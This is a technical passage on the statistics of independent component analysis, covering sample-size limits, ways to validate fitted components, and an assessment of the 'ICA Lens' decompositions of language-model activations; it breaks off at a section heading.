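*The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) gives a limit that applies to every method. With high probability, a large set of random directions in a fixed dimension contains two groups with no direction in common that can serve as the mixing-matrix columns of two noisy ICA models. The two models have almost identical data distributions. The difference between the distributions shrinks exponentially as the set grows, so the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows exponentially.

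The argument starts from mixtures of Gaussians, where each data point comes from one of several Gaussian clouds with different centres:

1. Take two separate sets of points that both fill a region densely. Weighted sums of Gaussian curves centred on either set can approximate the same smooth function with a tiny error.
2. Subtract one sum from the other. The result is almost zero everywhere.
3. Move the terms with negative weights to the other side. This gives two mixtures with no centres in common and almost the same distribution.
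4. Draw a Poisson-distributed number of points from a mixture and add them up. The numbers of points from each cloud are then independent Poisson variables, so the sum follows an ICA model with the centres as columns, once some extra noise has made the total noise Gaussian.

For $k^2$ random centres in $d$ dimensions, the difference between the two mixtures is below $e^{-C(k/\log k)^{1/d}}$ for some constant $C$. The problem is specific to low dimension because the exponent $1/d$ weakens the bound as $d$ grows. With $d = 768$ and $k$ equal to a million, $(k/\log k)^{1/d}$ is only 1.01, so the bound does not rule out telling the mixtures apart.

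Anderson and colleagues only sketch the proof for ICA, and their theorem ensures only that at least one source is of reasonable size. Some of the columns could therefore belong to sources too weak to find. The result still rules out a general guarantee for noisy mixtures of many sources in a few dimensions.

They also prove that the problem is usually absent in high dimensions. If we add a little random noise to every entry of any $d \times d(d-1)/2$ matrix, the squares of its columns are very likely to be linearly independent, and their smallest singular value is very likely to be at least $\sigma^2/d^7$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. For $d = 768$, $d^7$ is about $10^{20}$, so this bound again describes growth rates, and the estimate of 0.84 for random columns is a better guide.

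### An example with 7,680 sources

With many random columns in high dimension, each source is hard to recover mainly because the others mask it. Suppose $d = 768$ and $m = 7{,}680$, and each source is independently active with probability $p$, taking a Gaussian value when active. Each source then has excess kurtosis $3/p - 3$.

After whitening, the variance along any direction is 1. Along its own direction, a source contributes about $d/m = 0.1$ of that variance, and the other 7,679 sources contribute the rest. Only $0.1^2$, or one hundredth, of the source's excess kurtosis therefore remains, as under the dilution rule for Gaussian noise. The other sources add a little kurtosis.

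| | Active 0.1% of the time | Active 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Active sources in an average sample | 7.7 | 768 |
| Excess kurtosis of one source | 2,997 | 27 |
| Excess kurtosis along its own direction | 31 | 0.28 |
| Excess kurtosis along a random direction | 1.2 | 0.011 |
| Typical size of the source along its direction when active | 10 | 1 |
| Typical size of everything else along that direction | 0.95 | 0.95 |

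At 0.1% activity, the true directions stand out clearly in the exact distribution. An active source is about ten times as large as the background, so an analyst who knows its direction can usually tell when it is active and estimate its value. However, even with unlimited data, the kurtosis maximum lies about one degree from the true column because the other sources shift it.

At 10% activity, projecting the data onto a true source direction gives an excess kurtosis of 0.28. With a million samples, projecting onto the direction of a typical data point gives 0.59, so a search for high kurtosis would rank that direction above the true one. Even if the true direction were known, the projection would not show when the source was active, because the source's contribution is about as large as the background.

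For a true direction to exceed a typical data point, $(d/m)^2k_4$ must be larger than $d^2/n$. The dimension $d$ cancels, so $n$ must exceed $m^2/k_4$, which is about 20,000 samples at 0.1% activity and 2.2 million at 10%.

The first figure is too optimistic, because samples with few active sources vary greatly in length. The longest of a million whitened points has a length of about 70, compared with 28 for a typical one, and its direction has a false kurtosis of at least 24, which is close to 31. With ten million samples, the false kurtosis is about 3. The analyst can also check how many samples contribute to a component's kurtosis, since a real source is active in about 1,000 of every million samples, while a false one may depend on a single point.

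### What a fit with 768 components returns

Standard FastICA returns perpendicular directions in whitened data, and a 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 of them. FastICA therefore misses at least 6,912 of the 7,680 columns, whatever the sample size. *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* notes the same limit for tensor power iteration, which also requires linearly independent columns.

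The 768 directions do not accurately match a subset of the columns either. Two random columns are typically about 88 degrees apart after whitening, and these small departures from perpendicular add up. Starting from 768 exact columns and making them perpendicular all at once, as symmetric FastICA does, turns each by about 31 degrees. At 0.1% activity, this reduces a source's contribution to the kurtosis along its estimated direction from 30 to about 16.

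If the algorithm finds directions one at a time, the first ones can be accurate, but later ones get steadily worse. After 384 directions, the remaining space has 384 dimensions, and its closest direction to a typical missing column is 45 degrees away. After 691 directions, the angle is 72 degrees and such a column contributes 0.3, less than the 1.2 along a random direction. The last tenth of the components therefore need not correspond to any source.

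Dropping the perpendicularity constraint removes the limit of 768 directions. An analyst can run the one-unit version of FastICA from many random starts and collect the different directions it finds. If each successful run is equally likely to find any column, finding all 7,680 takes about 73,000 successful runs on average. Each run also has to get through the search phase, and the analyst has to discard directions that just follow a data point.

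## Checking a fitted decomposition

FastICA returns directions even for pure noise, so an analyst needs other evidence to decide which components to trust. The table lists six checks in the order to run them. A component that fails an early check needs no further attention.

| Check | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit Gaussian data of the same size | Structure that the search can find in noise | Data that are non-Gaussian in every direction |
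| 2. Measure non-Gaussianity on held-out data | Directions that fit a few samples | Mixtures of several sources |
| 3. Refit from random starts | A search that stops in different places | False directions that the sample itself favours |
| 4. Refit on halves and bootstrap samples | Large sampling error | Errors that all samples share |
| 5. Plot agreement against $n$ | Too few samples for the search to succeed | Convergence to a wrong direction |
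| 6. Test the remaining dependence | Incomplete separation and most dependent sources | Dependent sources with independent mixtures |

### Gaussian data as a null

The analyst draws $n$ samples from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real data and runs the same pipeline on them, including any dimension reduction. Repeating this 19 times and recording the non-Gaussianity of the most non-Gaussian component each time gives 19 values for pure noise. If the real data contained only noise, the value for their most non-Gaussian component would exceed all 19 with probability 1/20. This null is more precise than the $d^2/n$ baseline because it uses the same algorithm and contrast function as the real analysis.

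Finding such false components is usually called overlearning. Särelä and Vigário (2003) describe two forms of it in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, using artificial signals and magnetic recordings of the brain (MEG). With too few samples or a lot of noise, each estimated source is a single spike. When the power of the signals falls with frequency as $1/f$, the spikes widen into bumps, and they argue that this problem has no solution within the strict ICA model.

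Bumps appear because neighbouring samples in a slow signal nearly repeat each other. If 100,000 samples in 100 dimensions consist of constant blocks of 50, they contain only 2,000 distinct points, and counting only those raises $d^2/n$ from 0.1 to 5. A null that assumes independent samples is then far too lenient. For time series, the analyst can instead take the Fourier transform of every channel, add the same random phases to each, and transform back. This keeps the covariance and the spectrum but removes most non-Gaussian structure.

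Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018), in *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, show the effect of dimension on real scalp recordings. FastICA separated muscle activity from brain signals in a two-second recording with 9 electrodes. In another two-second recording, with 111 electrodes, it returned only bumps about 50 milliseconds long, even though they had filtered out slow drifts and used a contrast function recommended for avoiding overlearning. To reduce the problem, they ran ICA on small groups of neighbouring electrodes and combined the results.

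Comparison with a Gaussian null can't rule out data that are non-Gaussian in every direction. Suppose the samples are Gaussian, but their variance is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, changing in all dimensions at once. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, which exceeds the Gaussian null when $n$ is large. A second null covers this case by keeping the length of each whitened data point and replacing its direction with a random one.

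### Non-Gaussianity on held-out samples

For the second check, the analyst fits ICA on one part of the data, freezes the directions, and computes the excess kurtosis of each component on the rest. In Gaussian data, a direction aligned with a single training point has excess kurtosis close to zero on new samples.

The held-out components need rescaling to variance 1 first, because whitening also overfits. With twice as many training samples as dimensions, the variance of the held-out components averages about 2. For time series, the training and held-out data should be separate stretches with a gap between them, or the held-out data will contain near-copies of the training samples.

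Passing this check shows that a direction is non-Gaussian, but many mixtures are non-Gaussian too. A false solution halfway between two Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of 1.5 on any sample, and the data with changing variance still have 0.75. A real source can fail the check if it is active in so few samples that none fall in the held-out part.

### Random starts and Icasso

In 2003, Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *Icasso*, turned repeated fitting into a standard procedure:

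1. Run FastICA many times, changing the starting point, drawing a bootstrap sample each time, or both.
2. Compute the absolute correlation between every two estimated components, across all runs.
3. Cluster the components, repeatedly merging the two clusters with the highest average similarity.
4. Score each cluster by the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity to components outside it. An ideal cluster scores 1.
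5. Keep the most central member of each compact cluster.

The software package stabilized-ica still uses this scheme. Himberg and Hyvärinen tested it on about two minutes of MEG data (17,730 samples), reduced from 122 channels to 20 dimensions. Each analysis used 15 runs. In the one they report in detail, the top clusters included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat, biting muscles, and a digital watch. The fourth most reliable component had no known physiological explanation, although it reappeared in repeated analyses and with other settings.

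Different indices gave 9, 12 or 21 as the best number of clusters for the same data, so Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user and suggest starting with as many clusters as the data has dimensions.

Restarting the search on one fixed data set detects only search failures, such as the false solutions of FastICA. For example, a method might look for the two perpendicular directions in a plane with the largest summed fourth moment. As the pair rotates by an angle $\theta$, the sum varies as a constant plus a multiple of $\cos(4\theta-\phi)$, where $\phi$ depends on the sample, so it has a single peak in every quarter turn. A search that reaches the peak returns the same pair from every start, even if the data are purely Gaussian, and Icasso gives both clusters of estimates a nearly perfect score. Icasso's bootstrap mode avoids this problem because it resamples the data as well as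 changing the starting point.

### Independent halves

Fitting two separate halves of the data measures sampling error more directly. To compare the two fits, the analyst applies both unmixing matrices to the same data and computes the absolute correlation between each output of one fit and each output of the other. This is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions in whitened coordinates. The analyst then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

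The threshold for good agreement depends on the dimension. In a plane, two random pairs of perpendicular directions are on average 22.5 degrees apart after matching, a cosine of 0.92. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match has a cosine of about 0.12. Running the same comparison on the Gaussian null gives the right baseline for any dimension.

The angle between the directions fitted to the two halves also gives an error estimate for the full sample. If the squared error of a fit to all $n$ samples averages $V/n$, the squared error of a fit to each half averages $2V/n$, and the squared angle between the two half-sample directions averages $4V/n$. The error of the full fit is therefore about half that angle, as long as the angles are small and the only error is random.

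With several subjects or recording sessions, the analyst can compare those instead of halves of the data. *Code for Testing Independent Components* (Hyvärinen, 2011) provides a test of which components recur across subjects or sessions more consistently than expected by chance.

### Bootstrap samples

Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, used the bootstrap to find pairs of components that are hard to tell apart. They separated the data once, drew bootstrap samples from the separated outputs, and ran ICA on each sample. Each run returned a rotation close to the identity, which they split into one angle per pair of components. They calculated the variance of each angle across the samples and defined a component's uncertainty as the largest variance of any angle involving it. In a later paper, Meinecke and colleagues also used resampling to find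 groups of components that are stable as a whole even though the individual directions within them are unstable.

In artificial mixtures of two signals with different amounts of noise, the true error rose with the uncertainty estimated by the bootstrap. The bootstrap also helped to choose between algorithms. In a mixture of two audio signals, one uniform source and two Gaussian sources, it marked the three non-Gaussian sources as reliable for JADE. For TDSEP, which uses correlations over time, it marked only the audio signals as reliable, but with much lower uncertainty. TDSEP's true errors on the audio signals were below 0.01 degrees, compared with about 8 degrees for JADE.

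Their MEG experiment had 720 samples in 23 dimensions, so $d^2/n$ was 0.73. JADE found no reliable components, while TDSEP found three: a slow drift, a measurement artifact, and a signal that followed the 30-second periods of music and silence played to the subject.

The bootstrap is less likely than a split-half check to expose a false component driven by a single data point. Each data point appears in 63% of bootstrap samples, sometimes more than once, so a false spike can recur in most runs, but it can appear in only one of two separate halves. Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable when the sources are nearly Gaussian, for the same reasons as ordinary intervals.

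### Agreement as the sample grows

The agreement from a single split could be high or low by chance. Repeating the comparison with smaller pairs of subsets shows whether agreement improves with sample size $n$ at the expected rate. When the angle between matched directions is small, it should fall as $1/\sqrt n$, halving each time $n$ quadruples.

The curve is flatter at larger angles. If the total interference in each estimate is $T$, the cosine between the estimates averages $c = 1/(1+T)$, so plotting $\sqrt{1/c-1} = \sqrt T$ restores the $1/\sqrt n$ slope. The table gives the expected agreement for 768 sources with an excess kurtosis of 0.1, if the estimates reach the Cramér–Rao bound.

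| Samples in each half | Cosine between halves | Angle between halves | $\sqrt{1/c-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.68 | 47° | 0.68 |
| 2 million | 0.90 | 26° | 0.34 |
| 8 million | 0.97 | 14° | 0.17 |
| 32 million | 0.99 | 7° | 0.08 |

Departures from the expected slope can help to find the problem:

- Agreement that stays at the chance level suggests that the algorithm is stuck in the search phase that Ricci and colleagues studied. Once the search begins to succeed, agreement can improve much faster than $1/\sqrt n$.
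- If the angle stops shrinking, the fits may be settling on different local optima.
- If random halves agree but the first and second halves of a recording do not, the mixing or the sources probably changed over time.
- Sources with sharp edges, such as uniform ones, can give a steeper slope with a suitable algorithm.

A perfect slope does not rule out errors that all samples share. For example, the 8.3-degree error that noise caused in symmetric FastICA remains no matter how closely the halves agree.

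### Dependence between the components

The sixth check is whether the estimated components are independent. Ordinary correlation cannot establish this, but the correlation between the squares of two components is a simple alternative. For a false solution halfway between two sources, this correlation is 0.43 if the sources are Laplace and −0.43 if they are uniform.

Dependence can also come from the sources themselves. In the data with changing variance, the squares of any two components have a correlation of 0.09, and no rotation removes it. To distinguish this from incomplete separation, the analyst can rotate the pair. If the dependence disappears at some angle, the separation was probably incomplete.

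The correlation between squared components is very sensitive to outliers. Among 10,000 independent Gaussian pairs, one sample with the value 30 in both components raises it from about 0 to 0.98. *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation* (2025) points out that outliers can create dependencies that violate the ICA model. Distance correlation is zero only for independent variables, and a robust version limits the effect of outliers.

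768 components form 294,528 pairs, so a 5% test would flag nearly 15,000 of them by chance. With a million samples, even trivial dependence is significant, so the size of the dependence is more informative than its p-value. Pairwise tests also miss dependence that involves three components at once. If two components are independent coin flips between −1 and 1 and a third is their product, every pair is independent, although any two determine the third. Two Gaussian components pass a pairwise test however they are rotated, so it cannot replace the tests for Gaussian components.

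### A score that allows for noise

With noisy measurements, even the exact unmixing matrix gives dependent outputs, because the same noise enters several of them. Kumar, Sarkar, Bickel and Bean designed the score in *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* for this case. Let $F$ be a candidate unmixing matrix, $y = Fx$ its outputs and $C$ their covariance. For a vector $t$, the score is

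$$\Delta(t,F) = \left|\;\mathbb{E}\,e^{it^{\top}y}\;e^{-\frac12 t^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(C)\,t}\;-\;\prod_j \mathbb{E}\,e^{it_jy_j}\;e^{-\frac12 t^{\top}C\,t}\;\right|.$$

Without the two Gaussian factors, it would compare the joint characteristic function of the outputs with the product of the individual ones, which are equal if the outputs are independent. The factors cancel the effect of the noise as follows:

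1. At the correct $F$, the outputs are the sources plus Gaussian noise with some covariance $N$. The noise multiplies the joint function by $e^{-\frac12t^{\top}Nt}$ and the product by $e^{-\frac12t^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(N)t}$.
2. Since the sources are uncorrelated, $C = D + N$ for a diagonal matrix $D$.
3. After the correction, both sides contain $N$, $\operatorname{diag}(N)$ and $D$ once each, so their difference is zero.

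Kumar and colleagues prove that the score is zero for every $t$ only if $F$ is correct up to order and scale. This result requires non-Gaussian sources, although their theorem does not list that condition, because purely Gaussian data give a score of zero for every $F$. In practice, they average the score over random Gaussian vectors $t$. They show that, for data with light tails, the sampling error of this average falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

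The score is used to choose among the solutions of several algorithms. One experiment had five two-valued sources and 100,000 noisy samples. Changing how often each value occurred changed the sources' kurtosis. The table gives the median Amari index over 100 runs. An index of zero is perfect.

| Method | Excess kurtosis 994 | Excess kurtosis 2 | Excess kurtosis 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic-function contrast | 1.52 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
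| PEGI (fourth cumulants) | 0.007 | 0.017 | 1.80 |
| FastICA | 0.024 | 0.027 | did not converge |
| Solution with the lowest score | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| The same, without the noise correction | 1.52 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

No single algorithm did well throughout, but choosing by score gave a good solution in each case. Using the score to choose the best of 30 random starts also lowered the characteristic-function method's mean error to 0.39, from 0.51 with one start. In a harder test with nine sources of three kinds, choosing by score gave the best algorithm except at a few points where the top two were close.

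The score only ranks solutions, so the one with the lowest score may still be bad. It also needs changes in high dimensions. If the outputs have variance 1 and $t$ has independent standard Gaussian entries, the correction factors average $2^{-d/2}$, so every candidate scores below $10^{-115}$ in 768 dimensions. The analyst could use shorter vectors $t$ or apply the score to small groups of components.

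### How much dependence ICA can tolerate

Real sources are seldom exactly independent. In *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation*, Schell (2023) gives the example of people in a crowded room, whose voices are dependent because they are talking to each other. Comon's theorem does not cover this case, even when the dependence is weak. Schell therefore asks whether the error goes to zero as the sources approach independence.

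For one method, the answer is yes. The method looks for an unmixing matrix that makes several matrices of second- and third-order moments as close to diagonal as possible. Schell measures the dependence between the sources by a number $\delta$, which is zero when they are independent. If $\delta$ is below a certain threshold, the estimated unmixing matrix has the form

$$M(I+E)A^{-1},\qquad \lVert E\rVert \le c\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

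where $M$ only reorders and rescales the sources and $E$ contains the errors. A further theorem allows slightly nonlinear mixing as well. Schell also treats a finite sample as one more small departure from the ideal case, which gives a computable sample size for any desired accuracy.

The guarantee holds only if at most one source has a third moment of zero, which rules out two Laplace or two uniform sources. As the skewness of the sources shrinks, the constant $c$ grows and the threshold for $\delta$ falls. The constant also contains the factor $2d\sqrt{(d-1)d(2d-1)/6}$, which is about 19 million for 768 sources. Even for two sources, the bound on $\lVert E\rVert$ is 1.24 when $\delta$ is at the threshold, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is well below the threshold. Schell did not try to make the constants small, and actual errors may be far lower than the bound.

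Kurtosis-based estimates are also sensitive to slight dependence when the sources are nearly Gaussian. Suppose two uncorrelated sources have the same excess kurtosis $k_4$ and a slight dependence, $\mathbb{E}[s_1^3s_2] = 0.01$, with the other mixed fourth cumulants equal to zero. Kurtosis then peaks about $0.01/k_4$ radians from the true direction. This error is 0.2 degrees for sources with the kurtosis of a Laplace variable and nearly 6 degrees for an excess kurtosis of 0.1. More data do not reduce it.

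### A stable component that is not a source

Dependence between sources sometimes makes the estimates unstable. When Meinecke and colleagues computed the bootstrap uncertainty along a recording, they traced one peak to a stretch where the original signals were correlated. But estimates can also be stable and wrong when the sources are dependent.

Suppose each of two sources is active in half the samples, where it takes the value $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ at random, and is zero in the rest. Each has variance 1 and excess kurtosis −1. If they are independent, both are active in a quarter of the samples. The table shows what happens when they are active together less often, while each is still active in half the samples.

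| Samples with both active | Kurtosis of each source | Kurtosis of sum and difference | Directions that kurtosis favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (independent) | −1 | −0.5 | the sources |
| 1/6 | −1 | −1 | none |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | sum and difference |

Here the sum and difference are $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The answer is exactly right until the overlap falls to one sixth, below which the favoured directions jump by 45 degrees. Schell's theorem does not cover these symmetric sources, but its method also breaks down when two eigenvalues coincide.

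If the sources are never active together, the wrong answer passes all six checks. The data then have four equally likely values, and the sum and difference are independent, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Their kurtosis is the lowest possible on both training and held-out data. Restarts return the same components, and the outputs have no remaining dependence to detect. With 1,000 samples, the two halves typically agree to within about 2 degrees, and the angle between them falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

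No further analysis of these samples can reveal the error, because two independent coin flips mixed in the right way would produce exactly the same distribution. An experimenter could reveal it by switching off $s_2$. The two estimated components would then become identical, which would not happen if they had separate causes.

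## What the guarantee is worth for language-model activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Activations have 768 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers think that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. This weighted sum is the ICA equation $x = As$, with the features as sources.

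If the directions are unique, a list of them describes the model itself, and two laboratories should arrive at the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the hope that researchers could enumerate every feature and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. They point out that this hope presupposes a single, objective decomposition.

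The usual tool for decomposing language-model activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training can end in many different local optima, so SAEs lack the guarantee of a unique solution that ICA seems to offer.

### How ICA Lens fits its directions

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, a model from Alibaba. They treated each layer separately:

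1. Record one million activations at random token positions in Pile-10k, the first 10,000 documents of a large text collection called the Pile. Documents end after 1,024 tokens.
2. Divide each activation by its length. This step, row normalisation, limits the influence of a few tokens with enormous activations.
3. Centre and whiten the data, then run symmetric FastICA with tanh.
4. Accept the fit if every direction has nearly stopped turning. If some have not when the iteration limit is reached, accept it if 95% have, and mark the others as unstable.
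5. If the fit fails both rules, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The threshold for "nearly stopped" is $10^{-4}$. Standard FastICA software applies it to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between successive estimates of a direction, so a direction meets the threshold if it turned by less than 0.8 degrees in the last iteration.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers Liu and Han accepted. The strict rule requires every direction to pass, and the fallback requires 95% of them to pass.

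| Activations used | Raw, strict | Normalised, strict | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation and the fallback together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. They make FastICA usable on data where the standard version mostly fails to converge. Fitting also takes less compute than training SAEs. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

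### Kurtosis, context length and labels

Liu and Han then measured the excess kurtosis of the normalised activations along three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. SAE directions were clearly non-Gaussian, although SAEs are not trained to find non-Gaussian directions, and ICA directions had the highest kurtosis.

FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so a gap between ICA and random directions is expected even in noise. The SAE result is more informative because it shows that a different method also tends to find non-Gaussian directions.

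To find out what the components respond to, Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each one needs. They took the tokens where a component was strongest, typically about 20, and fed the model only the last one, two, three or more tokens of the passage. The component's context length was the length of the shortest text that returned it to the 15 strongest components with the same sign, capped at 11 tokens.

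Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only the token itself. A Gemma component for narratives centred on women had an excess kurtosis of 10 and needed 6.6 tokens on average.

For the third measurement, a human audit, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of three models, and expert annotators tried to describe what activated each one. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate the component if the label was correct. This expert judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

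These tests show that most of the components respond to something real. The component for "after" scored −22.4 and −22.7 on two new sentences containing the word, but −1.0 and 1.5 when another word replaced it. A direction that merely followed one training token would not separate the new sentences this way.

This component's excess kurtosis of 298 also makes sense. If its scores have variance 1 and an absolute value of about 22.6 whenever "after" appears, about 1,200 occurrences per million tokens would produce that kurtosis. That is a plausible frequency for a common word.

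However, the annotators did not label random directions or components of an untrained model under the same protocol, so the audit's result of 142 out of 150 has no baseline. The second expert also saw the first label before testing it.

### Why convergence does not show recovery

Nine GPT-2 layers passed the strict convergence rule with 1,000 activations, and eight passed with a million. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the algorithm recovered the model's true directions, since they should not be easier to find with a thousandth of the data.

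A thousand samples are too few for such a fit in 768 dimensions. In a dataset of this size, the direction through a typical data point has a false kurtosis of about 590. FastICA can converge on directions like this because its stopping rule doesn't depend on the true sources.

Liu and Han have since released new fits, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features, lists ICA Lens for GPT-2 Small as a November 2026 release. According to *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the new GPT-2 fit used all 5,468,216 available tokens and ran for 20 iterations in every layer. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* reports 50 iterations for every layer, with all 2,304 components. Identical counts across layers suggest that the number of iterations was fixed, so these fits may not have met the convergence rule.

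### Comparing the fits with the sample-size limits

Liu and Han did not compare their fits with the theoretical limits, but their published numbers allow a rough comparison. Efficient methods need on the order of $d^2$ samples, with an unknown constant. If that constant is close to 1, a million samples exceed the requirement for GPT-2 Small, where $d^2$ is about 590,000, but fall well short for Gemma, where it is 5.3 million. Even all 5,255,414 tokens that the Gemma card lists as available would fall slightly short.

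FastICA usually needs more samples when it starts from a random point. If every source had the median kurtosis of the audited components, its first step would need about 330,000 samples for GPT-2 and 17 million for Gemma, using the earlier estimate of $0.4\,d^3/k_4^2$.

The audit also gives the kurtosis of each component, which the next table compares with the baseline $d^2/n$ for a direction that follows one data point. The table leaves out five components from the embedding layers, where the sample size is different. The component numbers in the audit imply that Qwen has at least 1,940 dimensions.

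| Model | Baseline $d^2/n$ | Median kurtosis | Components below the baseline | Of these, labelled with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.59 | 23.5 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3 | 17 | 6 of 47 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | at least 3.8 | 20.5 | 6 of 48 | 0 |

Most components are far above the baseline. Annotators were highly confident in their labels for only 4 of the 12 components below it (33%), compared with 119 of the other 133 (89%). The baseline was derived for Gaussian noise, but it seems to pick out doubtful components in real activations too.

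One GPT-2 component has an excess kurtosis of −1.1, which a single large value cannot cause. The table counts this component as above the baseline because of the magnitude of its kurtosis. The component is non-Gaussian, but the annotators found no label for it.

A kurtosis baseline of 5.3 is probably too strict for the audited Gemma fit. None of the 47 components has an index above 890, which would be almost impossible if every layer had 2,304 components. Most layers must have converged only after the number of components was halved once or twice, to 1,152 or 576. The search then covers fewer dimensions, and the baseline drops to 1.3 or 0.33. Two components, with kurtosis of 0.4 and 0.5, are still below 1.3, though not below 0.33, and both had low-confidence labels. The 5.3 baseline does apply to the later release, which has 2,304 components per layer.

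The baseline matters most for the embedding layer, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Gemma's embedding table has 256,000 rows, so the baseline is 20.7. One audited component there responds to the word "kick" and has an excess kurtosis of 13, which is below the baseline. The second expert confirmed the label, but any direction that follows a few rows of the table will respond to exactly the tokens in those rows, so a correct label does not show that the direction is a source.

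Two things limit this comparison. Some whitened activations are probably much longer than average, which would raise the baseline. But tanh gives single points little weight, and components typically had about 20 tokens scoring at least half the maximum, which means few components can depend on a single token.

A more basic limitation is that Liu and Han do not mention held-out data. They fitted ICA on a million Pile-10k positions and computed kurtosis on a million positions from the same collection, so the reported values are best read as training values, and some of the kurtosis may be an effect of the search. The audit partly makes up for this by testing the labels on new sentences, but it does not measure kurtosis on them. A held-out check would have to split the data by document, because splitting by token would put tokens from the same document in both halves.

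### What correlated tokens do to the sample size

A million tokens from 10,000 documents average 100 per document, and tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and often a format. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that up to 80% of the variance of an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations of the 500 preceding tokens. Some of this is automatic, since 500 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would capture 22%, but they also found correlations between activations that changed with position in the text.

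*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect for individual SAE features, whose signals faded more slowly over successive tokens in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

Suppose each document contributes $b$ tokens, and the quantity to be averaged has correlation $\rho$ between any two tokens of the same document. The average is then as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

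independent samples. With $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, $b = 100$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the denominator is 5.95 and the effective sample size is about 168,000. That is less than $d^2$ for GPT-2 Small.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.01 leaves about 500,000 effective samples, and 0.2 leaves 48,000. Documents also differ in length, and one that fills the 1,024-token window contributes about 187 tokens, so the estimate of 168,000 is somewhat optimistic.

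The relevant correlation also differs between components. The error in the angle between two sources comes from averaging a product with one factor from each source. If the sources are independent and each factor has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens, the product has a correlation of 0.0025, which leaves about 800,000 effective samples. That number would fall to 168,000 if each factor had a correlation of about 0.22.

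A component for a single word probably has a much lower correlation than that, while one for a topic, such as immigration policy, could easily have a higher one. Topic components are therefore at a disadvantage because the same million tokens contain less independent information about them, and they also tend to have lower kurtosis. Features that matter for safety, such as deception, are more likely to resemble topics than single words.

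Taking more tokens from the same documents barely helps. With $\rho = 0.05$, using all 5.5 million tokens in Pile-10k raises the effective sample size only from 168,000 to 193,000, and it could not exceed 200,000 however many tokens the 10,000 documents contained. A million tokens from a million different documents would have an effective sample size of one million.

If GPT-2's activations were mixtures of independent sources, even 168,000 samples would be enough for a good estimate. For 768 Laplace sources, the Cramér–Rao bound allows an angular error as low as about 3 degrees. So the sample size is a serious problem for Gemma, but for GPT-2 the larger doubt is whether the ICA model applies.

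### Row normalisation rules out exact independence

After row normalisation, every activation has length 1. Suppose the normalised activation is $\mu + As$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $A$ is invertible and the sources are independent. Then $\lVert\mu + As\rVert^2 = 1$ for every sample. If we fix all the sources except $s_j$, this becomes a quadratic equation in $s_j$, which has at most two solutions. Since $s_j$ is independent of the other sources, its possible values don't depend on the values we fixed, so $s_j$ can take at most two values in total.

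Normalised activations therefore cannot have exactly independent sources unless every source takes only two values. The components in ICA Lens take many values, so Comon's theorem does not apply to them without modification.

Normalisation need not do much harm. If the data are spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions, fixing the length changes the average product of two squared coordinates by only about 0.3%. Normalisation may even reduce dependence, because without it a token with an unusually long activation has large values in many components at once. In real activations, the net effect could be more dependence or less, and ICA Lens lists the geometry of normalised activations as an open question under *Future projects*.

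### Shared context can change the answer

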